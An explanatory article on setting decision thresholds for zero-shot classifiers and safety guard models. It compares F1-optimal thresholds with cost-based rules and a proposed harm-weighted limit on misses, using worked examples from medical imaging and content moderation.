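# Choosing a zero-shot classifier's decision threshold under a limit on harm-weighted errors

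## Zero-shot classifiers, scores and thresholds

A zero-shot classifier is a pretrained model that sorts inputs into categories described in words, without training on labelled examples of the task. To find threatening comments on a forum, or chest X-rays that show tuberculosis, a user writes a description of the category, and the model gives each comment or image x a score, s(x). A higher score means stronger evidence that x belongs to the category. Someone must also choose the decision threshold, τ, which is the lowest score at which a moderator removes a comment or a doctor orders a second test.

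The usual way to choose a threshold is to try many on a set of labelled examples and keep the one with the highest F1, a single number that combines false positives and false negatives. F1 doesn't account for how much harm each error does. An alternative is to rule out every threshold whose harm-weighted error rate exceeds a stated limit, then choose the one with the highest F1 from those that remain. The harm-weighted error rate gives more weight to serious errors than to slight ones. Both methods apply a threshold to the classifier's scores and count the resulting errors.

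### Where the score comes from

The best-known source of zero-shot scores for images is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network turns images into vectors, and the other turns texts into vectors of the same length. Training raised the cosine similarity of matching pairs (the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) and lowered it for mismatched pairs. To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model computes the similarity between the image and each caption. It then multiplies the similarities by a constant and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the values and divides each result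 by their sum, so the final scores are positive and add up to 1.

The constant strongly affects the score. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) give it as 100 in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*. Suppose an X-ray has a similarity of 0.27 to a caption describing pneumonia and 0.25 to one describing healthy lungs. Multiplying by 100 turns the gap of 0.02 into 2, and the softmax then gives pneumonia a score of 0.88.

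An operator who can describe a category but not its opposite may put a threshold on the raw similarity instead. Bendou, Pasdeloup and colleagues found in *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification* (2024) that similarities fall in different ranges for different classes, so a cutoff that suits one class can fail for another. They use a language model to name objects that look confusingly like the target, then set the cutoff for each image partly by that image's similarity to those names.

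Text classifiers often rely on entailment, the relation between a text and a statement that follows from it. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, proposed turning each label into a sentence, for example "this text is about sports", and asking a model trained on general entailment data whether the input supports it. Many such models produce three raw outputs, or logits: one for entailment, one for contradiction and one for neither. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, reduces the three to one score:

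s = ℓ_entail − log(e^ℓ_neutral + e^ℓ_contradict)

This is the log-odds of entailment against the other two outcomes together. A value of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half.

The newest form of score comes from large language models, which compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If a prompt asks whether a message breaks a policy and demands "Yes" or "No", nearly all the probability falls on those two tokens, and the probability of "Yes" can serve as the score, as *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023) explains. Llama Guard, the safety filter that Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama Guard*, begins its output with "safe" or "unsafe" instead. Writing z for the logit of each word, the score is

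s(x) = e^z_unsafe / (e^z_unsafe + e^z_safe)

Developers have modified this method. *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "Yes" and of "No" before comparing them. The image filter in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) uses a constant in the formula to pull the score toward 0.5. *FlexGuard* (2026) writes a numeric risk score in its answer instead of using token probabilities.

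### From a score to a decision

Whatever the source of the score, the classifier flags x when s(x) ≥ τ, so lowering τ flags more inputs. Guard models usually output only a verdict, which in effect fixes the threshold at 0.5 without anyone having chosen it. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for local languages, recovers a score from the probability of the first token to compare models across all thresholds.

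Each decision has one of four outcomes, and a table of their counts is a confusion matrix. Safety work normally treats the harmful class as positive, as *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) does. A true positive (TP) is then a harmful input that the classifier flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless one that it lets through. A miss, or false negative (FN), is a harmful input left unflagged. A false alarm, or false positive (FP), is a harmless input flagged. Take an invented batch of 200 comments, 20 of which contain threats, and two possible thresholds:

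| | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats flagged (TP) | 12 | 17 |
| Threats missed (FN) | 8 | 3 |
| Harmless comments flagged (FP) | 6 | 18 |
| Harmless comments passed (TN) | 174 | 162 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are threats, TP/(TP + FP), or 12 out of 18 at the higher threshold. Recall is the share of threats that the classifier flags, TP/(TP + FN), or 12 out of 20. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, or 6 out of 180. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is 93% at τ = 0.5, but a classifier that flagged nothing would score 90%.

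*TRACE* (2026) points out that a guard model can achieve high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content. Flagging everything, on the other hand, brings recall to 1. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) and stays low if either one is low. In the example, the two thresholds have almost the same F1, though one lets 8 threats through and the other 3.

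Aarab tested 38 models of up to about 12 billion parameters as zero-shot text classifiers on 22 English datasets, averaging F1 over the classes in each dataset. The best model, which was designed to rank search results, reached an F1 of 0.72 overall, and the best entailment model reached 0.60. Performance varied widely by task, with the top model reaching 0.96 on the sentiment of Amazon reviews and 0.58 on threats in Wikipedia discussions. Aarab took the label that each model scored highest, so some of the shortfall in F1 may come from where the decision boundary fell rather than from the models' scores.

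### Calibrated scores

Choosing a threshold would be much easier if the classifier's scores, which range from 0 to 1, were reliable probabilities. Scores are calibrated when they match the true frequency of positives, so that 30% of inputs scored 0.3 are positive. With calibrated scores, an operator could estimate the number of missed threats at any threshold, without labelling any comments, by adding up the scores of the comments below it. For example, ten comments scored 0.1 would contain one threat on average.

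Zero-shot scores carry no such assurance. The softmax divides a total of 1 among whatever captions the user supplied, even when none of them fits. A category's description also doesn't indicate how common the category is, yet the same score should mean something different in a tuberculosis clinic than in a general screening programme. Entailment models are also trained on one sort of text and then applied to another. Chausson, Fourcade and colleagues (2025), in *The Insight-Inference Loop*, scored 1.3 million tweets about the 2020 US election against claims such as "Biden works for China". They found that the model was overconfident for some claims and underconfident for others, and that a threshold of 0.5 worked poorly.

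Researchers measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They group predictions by the model's confidence in its verdict, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports this error for nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average error for any guard was 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on models' responses. Several guards, including Llama Guard, assigned 90% to 100% confidence to most of their verdicts. A guard could also classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to get past safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

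CLIP's record is more mixed. Levine and colleagues measured average calibration errors from about 3% to 27%, depending on the version of the model and its training data. They reduced the error by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant learned from labelled data. A constant learned on one large image collection also helped on others. With two classes, though, temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores and keeps each score on the same side of 0.5 as before, so it changes no decisions for an operator who keeps the default cutoff.

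That default is often a poor choice. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, the F1 of two specialised guard models peaked at a threshold of around 0.1. Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, tended to flag too much, and its results hardly changed with the threshold. Scores that nearly all lay close to 0 or 1 would explain this, since changing τ would then reclassify few inputs.

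### The labels that a threshold still needs

A zero-shot classifier can score cases without having been trained on labelled examples of the task. Choosing a threshold by F1 does require labelled examples, because F1 is calculated from the numbers of true positives, misses and false alarms. A harm limit requires labelled examples too, along with a judgement of how serious each missed case would be.

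Strict definitions of "zero-shot" therefore exclude a tuned threshold. Yin and colleagues require that the classifier never encounter labelled data for the target labels during development, and Aarab rules out labelled examples even for choosing between models. Practice has been looser from the start. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that while developing CLIP they repeatedly consulted full validation sets, often with thousands of examples, a practice they call unrealistic for true zero-shot use. Llama Guard was trained on safety data labelled under its own policy, so it works zero-shot only when a user gives it a new policy in the prompt. Bendou and colleagues use no labels for the target task, but they still rely on labelled data, because they borrow the cutoff that gave the best F1 over 1,000 artificial tasks built from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection.

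Researchers can set a threshold with few labels. The procedure used by Chausson and colleagues first shows the researcher a tweet with a score of 0.5. If the tweet contains the claim, the threshold is probably lower, and if it doesn't, the threshold is probably higher. The procedure updates its estimate and picks the next tweet accordingly. The estimate settled after about 21 labels per claim, or some 20 minutes' work, which is why they call the method "few-shot". But for five of the 12 claims, none of the labeled tweets both contained the claim and scored above the final threshold, so they excluded those five. A couple of dozen labels may be enough to set a threshold, but they are far too few to establish how often a serious case scores below it.

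### BiomedCLIP on chest X-rays

*Does Bigger Mean Better?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of threshold can affect a classifier's results. The study tested BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-like model specialised for medical images, on detecting pneumonia in one public set of chest X-rays and tuberculosis in another. The researchers wrote five captions for each class and averaged their vectors. They first assigned each image to the class with the higher similarity, which with two classes is a threshold of 0.5. Then they searched a labelled validation set for the threshold with the best F1 and applied it to separate test images.

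| | Threshold | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, default | 0.5 | 0.766 | 0.775 |
| Pneumonia, tuned | 0.076 | 0.854 | 0.884 |
| Tuberculosis, default | 0.5 | 0.653 | 0.481 |
| Tuberculosis, tuned | 0.020 | 0.779 | 0.768 |

The model did not change, so the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient's image scores higher than a healthy one's, stayed at 0.923 for pneumonia and 0.857 for tuberculosis. BiomedCLIP already ranked the images fairly well, but the default threshold made poor use of that ranking. Tong and colleagues call their procedure calibration, but it moves only the threshold and leaves the scores uncalibrated.

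The following counts are calculated from the published figures and test set sizes. At the default threshold, BiomedCLIP found 32 of 101 tuberculosis cases and raised no false alarms. At a threshold of 0.020, it found 73, with 16 false alarms among 98 healthy images. For pneumonia, tuning removed 96 misses and added 41 false alarms. The tuberculosis threshold is somewhat doubtful because it was chosen using only about 66 validation images and is at the bottom of the reported search range. A lower threshold might have done better.

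Tong and colleagues also trained a small conventional network on the labelled X-rays for comparison. On pneumonia, the tuned BiomedCLIP had a slightly higher F1 than the small network, 0.884 to 0.880. By the same arithmetic, however, the small network caught 39 more pneumonia cases and raised 53 more false alarms. A hospital concerned mainly about untreated pneumonia would have reason to prefer the small network despite its lower F1.

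## What a threshold chosen for F1 optimises

Any search for a single best threshold has to trade one kind of error against the other at some rate. The search that tuned BiomedCLIP's threshold for F1 did this without any information about how bad an untreated pneumonia is compared with an unnecessary second test. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014), Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy derived the rule that sets the rate for F1. The rate depends on how well the classifier performs and how common positives are, not on how much harm each error causes.

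### The rule behind the best F1

The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of actual positives (TP + FN) plus the number of flagged inputs (TP + FP). Half of F1 is therefore

F1/2 = TP / (positives + flagged)

Now lower the threshold slightly, so that the classifier flags a thin slice of further inputs, of which a are positive and c are negative. The numerator grows by a and the denominator by a + c. A fraction rises when the amounts added to its top and bottom stand in a higher ratio than the fraction itself, much as a student's average rises after an above-average mark. So F1 goes up if

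a/(a + c) > F1/2

In words, flagging the slice pays if its share of positives is more than half the current F1. Lipton and colleagues state the condition in odds. The rule that maximises F1 flags a score when the odds of a positive at that score, a/c, are at least

J = TP/(TP + FP + FN)

with the counts taken at the optimum. J is the Jaccard index, the overlap between the flagged inputs and the true positives of the dataset divided by everything in either group. Their proof fixes the decision for all scores except those in one small interval, compares F1 with that interval flagged and unflagged, and lets the interval shrink to a point.

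The theorem doesn't require calibrated scores. When the odds of a positive rise with the score, its rule is a single threshold at the score where the odds reach J, but the theorem doesn't give that score. If the scores are calibrated, the share of positives at score s is s, so the best threshold is F*/2, where F* is the highest F1 that any threshold achieves. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold never exceeds 0.5.

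Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, checked the prediction on a classifier trained to detect 19 values, such as security and achievement, in news and party manifestos. Its best F1, averaged over the values, was 0.335, which implies a threshold of about 0.17. The thresholds they found by search were higher, between 0.23 and 0.29. But the classifier's probabilities were too high in that range. Only 18% to 20% of the sentences with such scores actually expressed the value, which is close to the 0.17 that the theorem predicts.

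### The price of a miss

A rule based on costs looks similar but behaves differently. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. If an input is positive with probability p, leaving it alone costs p × C_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p ≥ C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the standard reference for this rule. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. This threshold doesn't depend on how good the classifier is or how common positives are.

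Setting the two thresholds equal shows that an F1 search implicitly counts one miss as 1/J = (2 − F*)/F* false alarms.

| Best F1 | Threshold on calibrated scores | False alarms equal to one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 1.1 |
| 0.76 | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 9 |

Suppose the threshold with the highest F1 on a validation set gives 72 true positives, 18 false alarms and 28 misses. F1 is 0.76 and J is 72/118, or 0.61, so each miss counts as much as 1/J, or about 1.6, false alarms. Catching 10 more positives would raise F1 if it added at most 16 false alarms. F1 gives every miss the same weight, whether the missed text is a vague threat or a detailed plan to attack a school.

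In *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (2015), Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet proved that this equivalence holds on any finite dataset and for any set of classifiers. The classifier with the best F1, F*, also has the smallest weighted sum of errors when a miss has weight 1 − F*/2 and a false alarm has weight F*/2. Applying different thresholds to one model's scores gives such a set of classifiers, so the result also holds for uncalibrated zero-shot scores. Judging by BiomedCLIP's test results, tuning for F1 counted a missed case of pneumonia as about 1.3 false alarms and a missed case of tuberculosis as about 1.6. The missed tuberculosis case counts for more only because BiomedCLIP is worse at detecting tuberculosis.

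F1 rewards correcting a miss more than correcting a false alarm, even though its formula is symmetric in FP and FN. Correcting a miss also adds a true positive, which raises F1 further, while correcting a false alarm adds only a true negative, which F1 ignores. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes F1 as treating the two errors equally, as people often do, but its experiment shows the difference. Marwah and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five security datasets and compared the threshold with the best F1 to the one with the lowest weighted error. When both errors had the same weight, the two thresholds did equally well on three datasets, but the F1 threshold had a higher weighted error on credit card fraud and on a private set of software vulnerabilities. Marwah and colleagues attribute this partly to class imbalance.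 The theorem gives a more exact explanation. F1 was above 0.94 on the first three datasets, which implies that a miss has close to the same weight as a false alarm, but about 0.80 and 0.58 on the other two, which implies that a miss has 1.5 and 2.4 times the weight.

The gap widened when the two kinds of error had unequal weights. When a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm, choosing the threshold to minimise weighted error reduced that error by 33% on average across the five datasets. When a false alarm counted ten times as much as a miss, the average reduction was 65%. These figures may be somewhat overstated, because the study seems to have chosen and compared the thresholds on the same validation data.

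Rare harms bring out the dependence on the base rate. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a formula that, for F1, reduces to

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + r × false-alarm rate)

where r is the number of negatives per positive. As positives become rarer, r grows and the false-alarm rate dominates. Take an invented message filter with two possible thresholds:

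| | Strict about flagging | Ready to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 20% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| F1 if 1 message in 100 is harmful | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| F1 if 1 message in 100,000 is harmful | 0.036 | 0.018 |

In the rarer case, a million messages include ten harmful ones. The first threshold catches two and the second catches nine, but the second also raises 900 more false alarms, or about 129 for each additional catch. At an F1 of 0.036, a miss counts as only 55 false alarms, so the search selects the first threshold, which misses eight of the ten. If the messages were requests for help with a biological weapon, reviewing 900 more in a million would be a small burden for catching seven more of them.

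### Flagging everything, and other side effects

The same rule has the odd consequence that a useless classifier should flag everything. Suppose a classifier gives every input the same score, so every slice contains positives at the base rate b. Flagging everything yields an F1 of 2b/(1 + b). Half of that is less than b, so each slice is worth flagging under the rule. Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging everything maximises expected F1 for such a classifier, however rare the positives are.

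An operator with a single category would notice the problem, since F1 would be only 0.18 at a base rate of 10%, but it can go unseen when there are many categories. Lipton and colleagues assigned subject headings to biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853, setting thresholds to maximise macro-F1, the average of F1 over the headings. The system performed well overall but attached several very rare headings to more than a third of the test documents. One of these was "Platypus", which had a threshold of 0.00023. They had compressed the text data to speed up training, which had probably removed the unusual words that identified those topics. A moderation system that tunes a separate threshold for each of many kinds of harm could fail in the same way, with its least reliable categories producing the most flags.

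When maximising F1, the decision on each input also depends on the rest of the batch. An input with a 10% chance of being positive is flagged if every other input has a lower chance. In a large batch where every other input has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold rises to 1/3 and the same input is not flagged. Under the cost-based rule, the other inputs don't affect the decision.

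In practice, operators don't know the true score distributions, and the threshold that performs best on a labelled sample may do so by chance. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse, after the auction bidder who wins by overestimating the prize. Accuracy is less affected because every example in the sample contributes to its estimate at every threshold, while F1 at a high threshold depends on the few examples above it.

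They illustrate the problem with scores that are pure noise, for which the right choice is to flag everything. A threshold that flags only the top-scoring example catches a positive with probability b, the base rate. When it does, it has a higher F1 on the sample than flagging everything if the sample has fewer than (1 − b)/b² examples, or about 9,900 when 1% are positive. In simulations with a million examples per run, the chosen thresholds still shifted from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing as the base rate fell. The validation set behind BiomedCLIP's tuberculosis threshold is tiny by comparison, although the model's scores are far from noise and tuberculosis was common in the sample.

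A trained classifier with a reasonable amount of data can show a milder form of this instability. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish-language model that detects posts stigmatising people who stutter. Its developers trained it 20 times from different random starting points and each time chose the threshold with the best macro-F1 on validation data. The thresholds averaged 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.23. On test data, the tuned thresholds and a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave the same average macro-F1, 85.17%, but the tuned thresholds missed an average of 102 stigmatising posts, compared with 109 for the fixed one. F1 was nearly flat over a wide range of thresholds, so small chance differences in the sample could greatly change which threshold was chosen, and the number of misses changed with it.

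### Why F1 is still the default

An operator can compute F1 from labelled examples alone, without estimating how much harm a missed threat would do. F1 also avoids the main weakness of accuracy when one class is rare. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) notes that ignoring true negatives is useful in tasks such as document search, where a system shouldn't get credit for the huge number of irrelevant documents it correctly leaves out. F1 is a sensible choice for comparing several models on the same data when nobody yet knows how they will be used.

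*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) points out that misclassification costs can be difficult to estimate and often differ from one example to the next, and that the classifier with the lowest cost on development data may not have the lowest cost in use. But it also notes that standard metrics, which leave costs out, still set them implicitly, "in an uncontrolled and potentially incorrect manner".

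In 2026, Yeste and Rosso still describe choosing one threshold by macro-F1 as the usual practice in the shared task that supplied their data. With thresholds tuned this way, the classifier found 28% more mentions of values than expert annotators had, while with the default of 0.5 it found 39% fewer. A third method set each value's threshold so that the classifier applied the label as often as the annotators did, and it came within 1% of the annotators' total. Its macro-F1 was 0.336, against 0.335 for the tuned threshold, so F1 barely distinguished the two methods even though the tuned threshold applied labels much more often.

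*FlexGuard* deals more directly with harm. Its moderation model scores content from 0 to 100, and its benchmark sorts content into five tiers of severity, from benign to extreme. Operators can use fixed thresholds of 20, 40 or 60 for strict, moderate or loose enforcement, each matching a boundary between tiers. If they have labelled validation data, they can instead try every threshold and keep the one that maximises a chosen metric, "F1 by default". This search uses only safe and unsafe labels. Under strict enforcement, everything above benign is unsafe, so missing an extreme item lowers F1 no more than missing a mildly harmful one.

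Tuning the threshold raised the average F1 of FlexGuard's model from 80.3% to 81.8% on prompts and from 78.7% to 80.3% on responses. But under moderate enforcement, the fixed threshold of 40 scored about half a point higher than the tuned one on both. That gap may be chance, but it is consistent with a winner's curse from tuning on a validation set of a few hundred examples.

Existing software supports choosing a threshold by criteria other than F1. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, includes an example that chooses a credit model's threshold by cost, counting an approved bad loan five times as much as a refused good one. Some safety researchers also set a limit on one type of error. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), for example, selects the threshold with the highest recall within a limit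 on false alarms.

### Whether F-beta solves the problem

The obvious repair is to keep F1 and give recall more weight. F-beta does this with a parameter β:

F_β = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

F-beta equals F1 when β is 1, and larger values of β favour recall. By the same argument from slices, the best threshold on calibrated scores is F*/(1 + β²), where F* is now the best F-beta. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues give the implied costs as 1 + β² − F* for a miss and F* for a false alarm.

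F-beta can therefore give misses more weight, but how many false alarms a miss counts as depends on the best achievable F-beta as well as on β. With β = 2, a miss counts as 5.25 false alarms if the best F-beta is 0.8, and as 9 if it is 0.5. An operator who wanted a miss to count as exactly 10 false alarms would need a β of about 2.8 if the best F-beta were 0.8, and about 2.1 if it were 0.5. They would have to find that β by trial, because changing β also changes the best F-beta. An operator who knows how many false alarms a miss should count as can put that number straight into the cost-based rule. Marwah and colleagues say that practitioners seldom use the weighted version because it isn't obvious which weight corresponds to which costs.

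No single β is right for all base rates. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, proved that as positives become rarer, every F-beta ends up ranking classifiers by precision alone. In the message filter above, with one harmful message in 100,000, F-beta with β = 2 still gives the higher score to the threshold that misses eight out of ten harmful messages. Reversing the order takes a β of about 4, or about 12.5 if harmful messages are ten times rarer.

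Piérard and colleagues give a formula for the best β, by which they mean the one whose ranking lies midway between those produced by precision and by recall. On the leaderboard of a medical imaging challenge with 16 entries, the formula gave 0.43, which weights precision more heavily than F1 does. The formula does not account for the harm a missed diagnosis does to a patient.

Even with a well-chosen β, F-beta gives every miss the same weight. It can't distinguish a threshold that misses five insults from one that misses five death threats, which would take a separate severity weight for each case. F-beta also sets no limit on misses. The search returns the highest-scoring threshold even if every candidate misses too many serious cases for the operator to accept. The cost-based rule sets no limit either. It minimises a total, and when false alarms are numerous enough, the threshold with the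 lowest total may miss most of the positives.

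## The harm-weighted error rate and how its limit is set

The harm-weighted miss rate, H(τ), counts each miss according to its severity, and an operator can set a ceiling on it. Each positive case i in a labelled sample has a weight, w_i, which reflects how much harm would follow from missing it. H(τ) is the share of the total weight that the classifier misses at threshold τ:

H(τ) = Σ w_i · 1{s(x_i) < τ} / Σ w_i

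Both sums run over the positives only. The term 1{s(x_i) < τ} is 1 if the classifier does not flag case i and 0 if it does. The operator chooses a limit α and accepts only thresholds at which H(τ) ≤ α.

Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves H unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. With equal weights, H is the plain miss rate, or 1 minus recall. With unequal weights,

H = miss rate × (average weight of the missed positives / average weight of all positives)

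The weights affect the harm-weighted error rate, H, only when severity is related to how easily the classifier detects a case. A classifier that misses 10% of the mild cases and 10% of the severe ones has an H of 10% whatever the weights are.

### Four other measures of missed harm

The limit could be set on several other quantities, and the same classifier can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose two filters are tested on the same 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful: 60 mildly (weight 1), 30 seriously (weight 3) and 10 extremely (weight 9). The weights of the 100 harmful messages add up to 240.

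| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild messages missed, of 60 | 20 | 4 |
| Serious messages missed, of 30 | 1 | 3 |
| Extreme messages missed, of 10 | 0 | 5 |
| False alarms | 300 | 100 |
| Plain miss rate | 21% | 12% |
| H | 9.6% | 24.2% |
| Missed weight per 1,000 messages | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| False omission rate | 0.22% | 0.12% |

Under a limit of 15%, filter A passes on H and fails on the plain miss rate, and filter B does the opposite. Filter B makes fewer mistakes overall but lets through half of the extreme messages.

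Harm per case handled divides the missed weight by the number of all messages, including harmless ones. It equals H multiplied by the average weight of a harmful message and by the share of messages that are harmful. If harmful messages became three times as common, with the same mix of severities, filter A's figure would rise from 2.3 to 6.9 per 1,000 while its H stayed at 9.6%. The filter would then exceed a ceiling of 5 per 1,000 even though it worked as well as before. A company answerable for total damage may want that, but H is the better measure of the filter itself.

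The false omission rate is the share of unflagged cases that are positive, FN/(FN + TN). *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) defines risk this way for language-model workflows such as blocking prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. The false omission rate is useful to someone relying on a negative result, such as a patient who wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. But it depends heavily on how common positives are. A filter that flagged none of the 10,000 messages would have a false omission rate of only 1%, although its H would be 100%. In a clinic where 900 of 1,000 patients are ill, a test that missed 45 of them and cleared 60 of the 100 healthy patients would have a miss rate of 5% and a false omission rate of 43%.

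A weighted total counts false alarms as well as misses. If a false alarm has a weight of 0.2 and a missed mild message a weight of 1, filter A's total is 23 + 60 = 83 and filter B's is 58 + 20 = 78. Filter B has the lower total, despite missing five extreme messages, because its false alarms add 40 less than filter A's and its misses add only 35 more. If the weight of a false alarm is 0.1, filter A has the lower total, 53 against 68. H excludes false alarms, so reducing them can't offset missed weight. But flagging everything satisfies a limit on H, so the operator needs a second criterion, such as F1, to choose among the thresholds that meet the limit.

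### Where severity weights come from

Weights often start as severity tiers. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), a study of AI answers to radiology questions, two radiologists and a final-year resident rated the severity of wrong answers. They were blinded so that impressions of a model's performance wouldn't affect their ratings. A high-severity error was a wrong diagnosis that could plausibly cause substantial harm, a major delay or risky treatment. A moderate error could cause a delay or poorer treatment with limited or reversible effects. The study used the tiers to describe and group errors and kept them separate from its accuracy figures. Computing H also requires deciding how many moderate errors are as bad as one high-severity error, which the definitions don't specify.

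Experts can also rate individual decisions. The medical benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) has 12,747 expert annotations of 4,249 options for managing patients, an average of three per option. Following the advice of the 20 language models and four clinical AI tools tested could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This suggests that a measure based on misses would cover much of the severe harm in medicine, although leaving out a treatment is not quite the same as leaving a case unflagged.

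A third source is an estimate of losses. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) puts the cost of unnecessary treatment for syphilis at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost of a missed case, and uses a thirtieth for illustration. Under the cost-based rule, this range gives thresholds from about 0.09 down to 0.01 on calibrated scores. Even for a familiar disease with an established treatment, the estimate leaves a wide choice of thresholds. These figures compare a miss with a false alarm, but calculating H requires comparing one missed case with another, such as early syphilis with syphilis in pregnancy.

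Harm doesn't always add up in proportion to its quantity, either. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West recount the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr described a way of valuing risk in which disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Someone who shares that view can't set the weights in proportion to days of disability, because the year-long case needs more than 365 times the weight of the one-day case.

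Ratings by language models are cheap but raise a different problem. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three models to judge the severity of harm in other models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts. The study treats the scores as ordinal, so a higher score indicates more harm, but twice the score doesn't indicate twice the harm. An operator who put such scores directly into H would be assuming ratios of harm that the judges didn't provide.

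### How much the weights matter

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested what happens when the weights change. They had five vision-language models answer questions about medical images, then measured how many answers a hospital could accept without review if at most 20% of the accepted answers were wrong. That number depends on the confidence score used. They compared several, including a score from BICR, a small network trained on a model's internal states; P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct; and the average log-likelihood of the answer's tokens.

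For a sensitivity check, a language model sorted 41 types of question into low, moderate and high harm tiers, and the researchers reviewed the result. A question about the type of scan, for example, is less consequential than one about an abnormality. The study then weighted each answer by its tier when calculating the error rate and coverage, the share of the workload accepted.

| Coverage at 20% error | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1, 2, 4 | Weights 1, 3, 9 |
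|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, BICR | 34.6% | 24.6% | 19.9% |
| SLAKE, P(True) | 29.5% | 20.9% | 16.3% |
| SLAKE, log-likelihood | 25.1% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| GMAI-MMBench, BICR | 4.5% | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| GMAI-MMBench, log-likelihood | 10.9% | 12.0% | 12.4% |

On each dataset, the ranking of the confidence scores was the same under all three schemes, except that two neighbouring scores on SLAKE swapped places. The attainable coverage changed much more. On SLAKE, the steepest weights cut it roughly in half for every score, while on GMAI-MMBench it rose slightly.

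The results differed because accuracy changed with harm in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. On SLAKE, the models were less accurate on higher-harm questions, so the confident answers were mostly to low-harm questions and the extra weight fell on answers that the system couldn't accept. On GMAI-MMBench, the models were more accurate on high-harm questions, and diagnosis and severity grading were among their best tasks. Likewise, weights raise H only if the classifier is worse at detecting severe cases. An operator can't know in advance which pattern will hold.

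No clinician validated the tiers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also chose each threshold on the same answers they scored it on, so the coverage figures are the most that a perfect choice of threshold could reach. Unlike H, their weighted error rate divides the weight of wrong answers by the weight of accepted answers, which makes it similar to a weighted false omission rate.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers, called probes, that read the internal activations of Google's Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 5 on the miss rate, 2 on the false-alarm rate for harmless but suspicious-looking security questions, and 50 on the false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic. They wanted the probes almost never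 to flag ordinary requests, but thought it acceptable to flag a legitimate security question now and then.

A safety filter's weights can penalise false alarms ten times as heavily as misses and still make each missed attack count far more than each false alarm, because the weights apply to error rates, not to single errors. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, one missed attack changes the miss rate about 100,000 times as much as one false alarm changes the false-alarm rate. With the tenfold weight on false alarms, one missed attack still counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms. Anyone who quotes a ratio of weights should therefore state whether it applies to rates or to individual cases.

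Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, and they published both sets of results. For the type of probe they selected for further experiments, the change had these effects:

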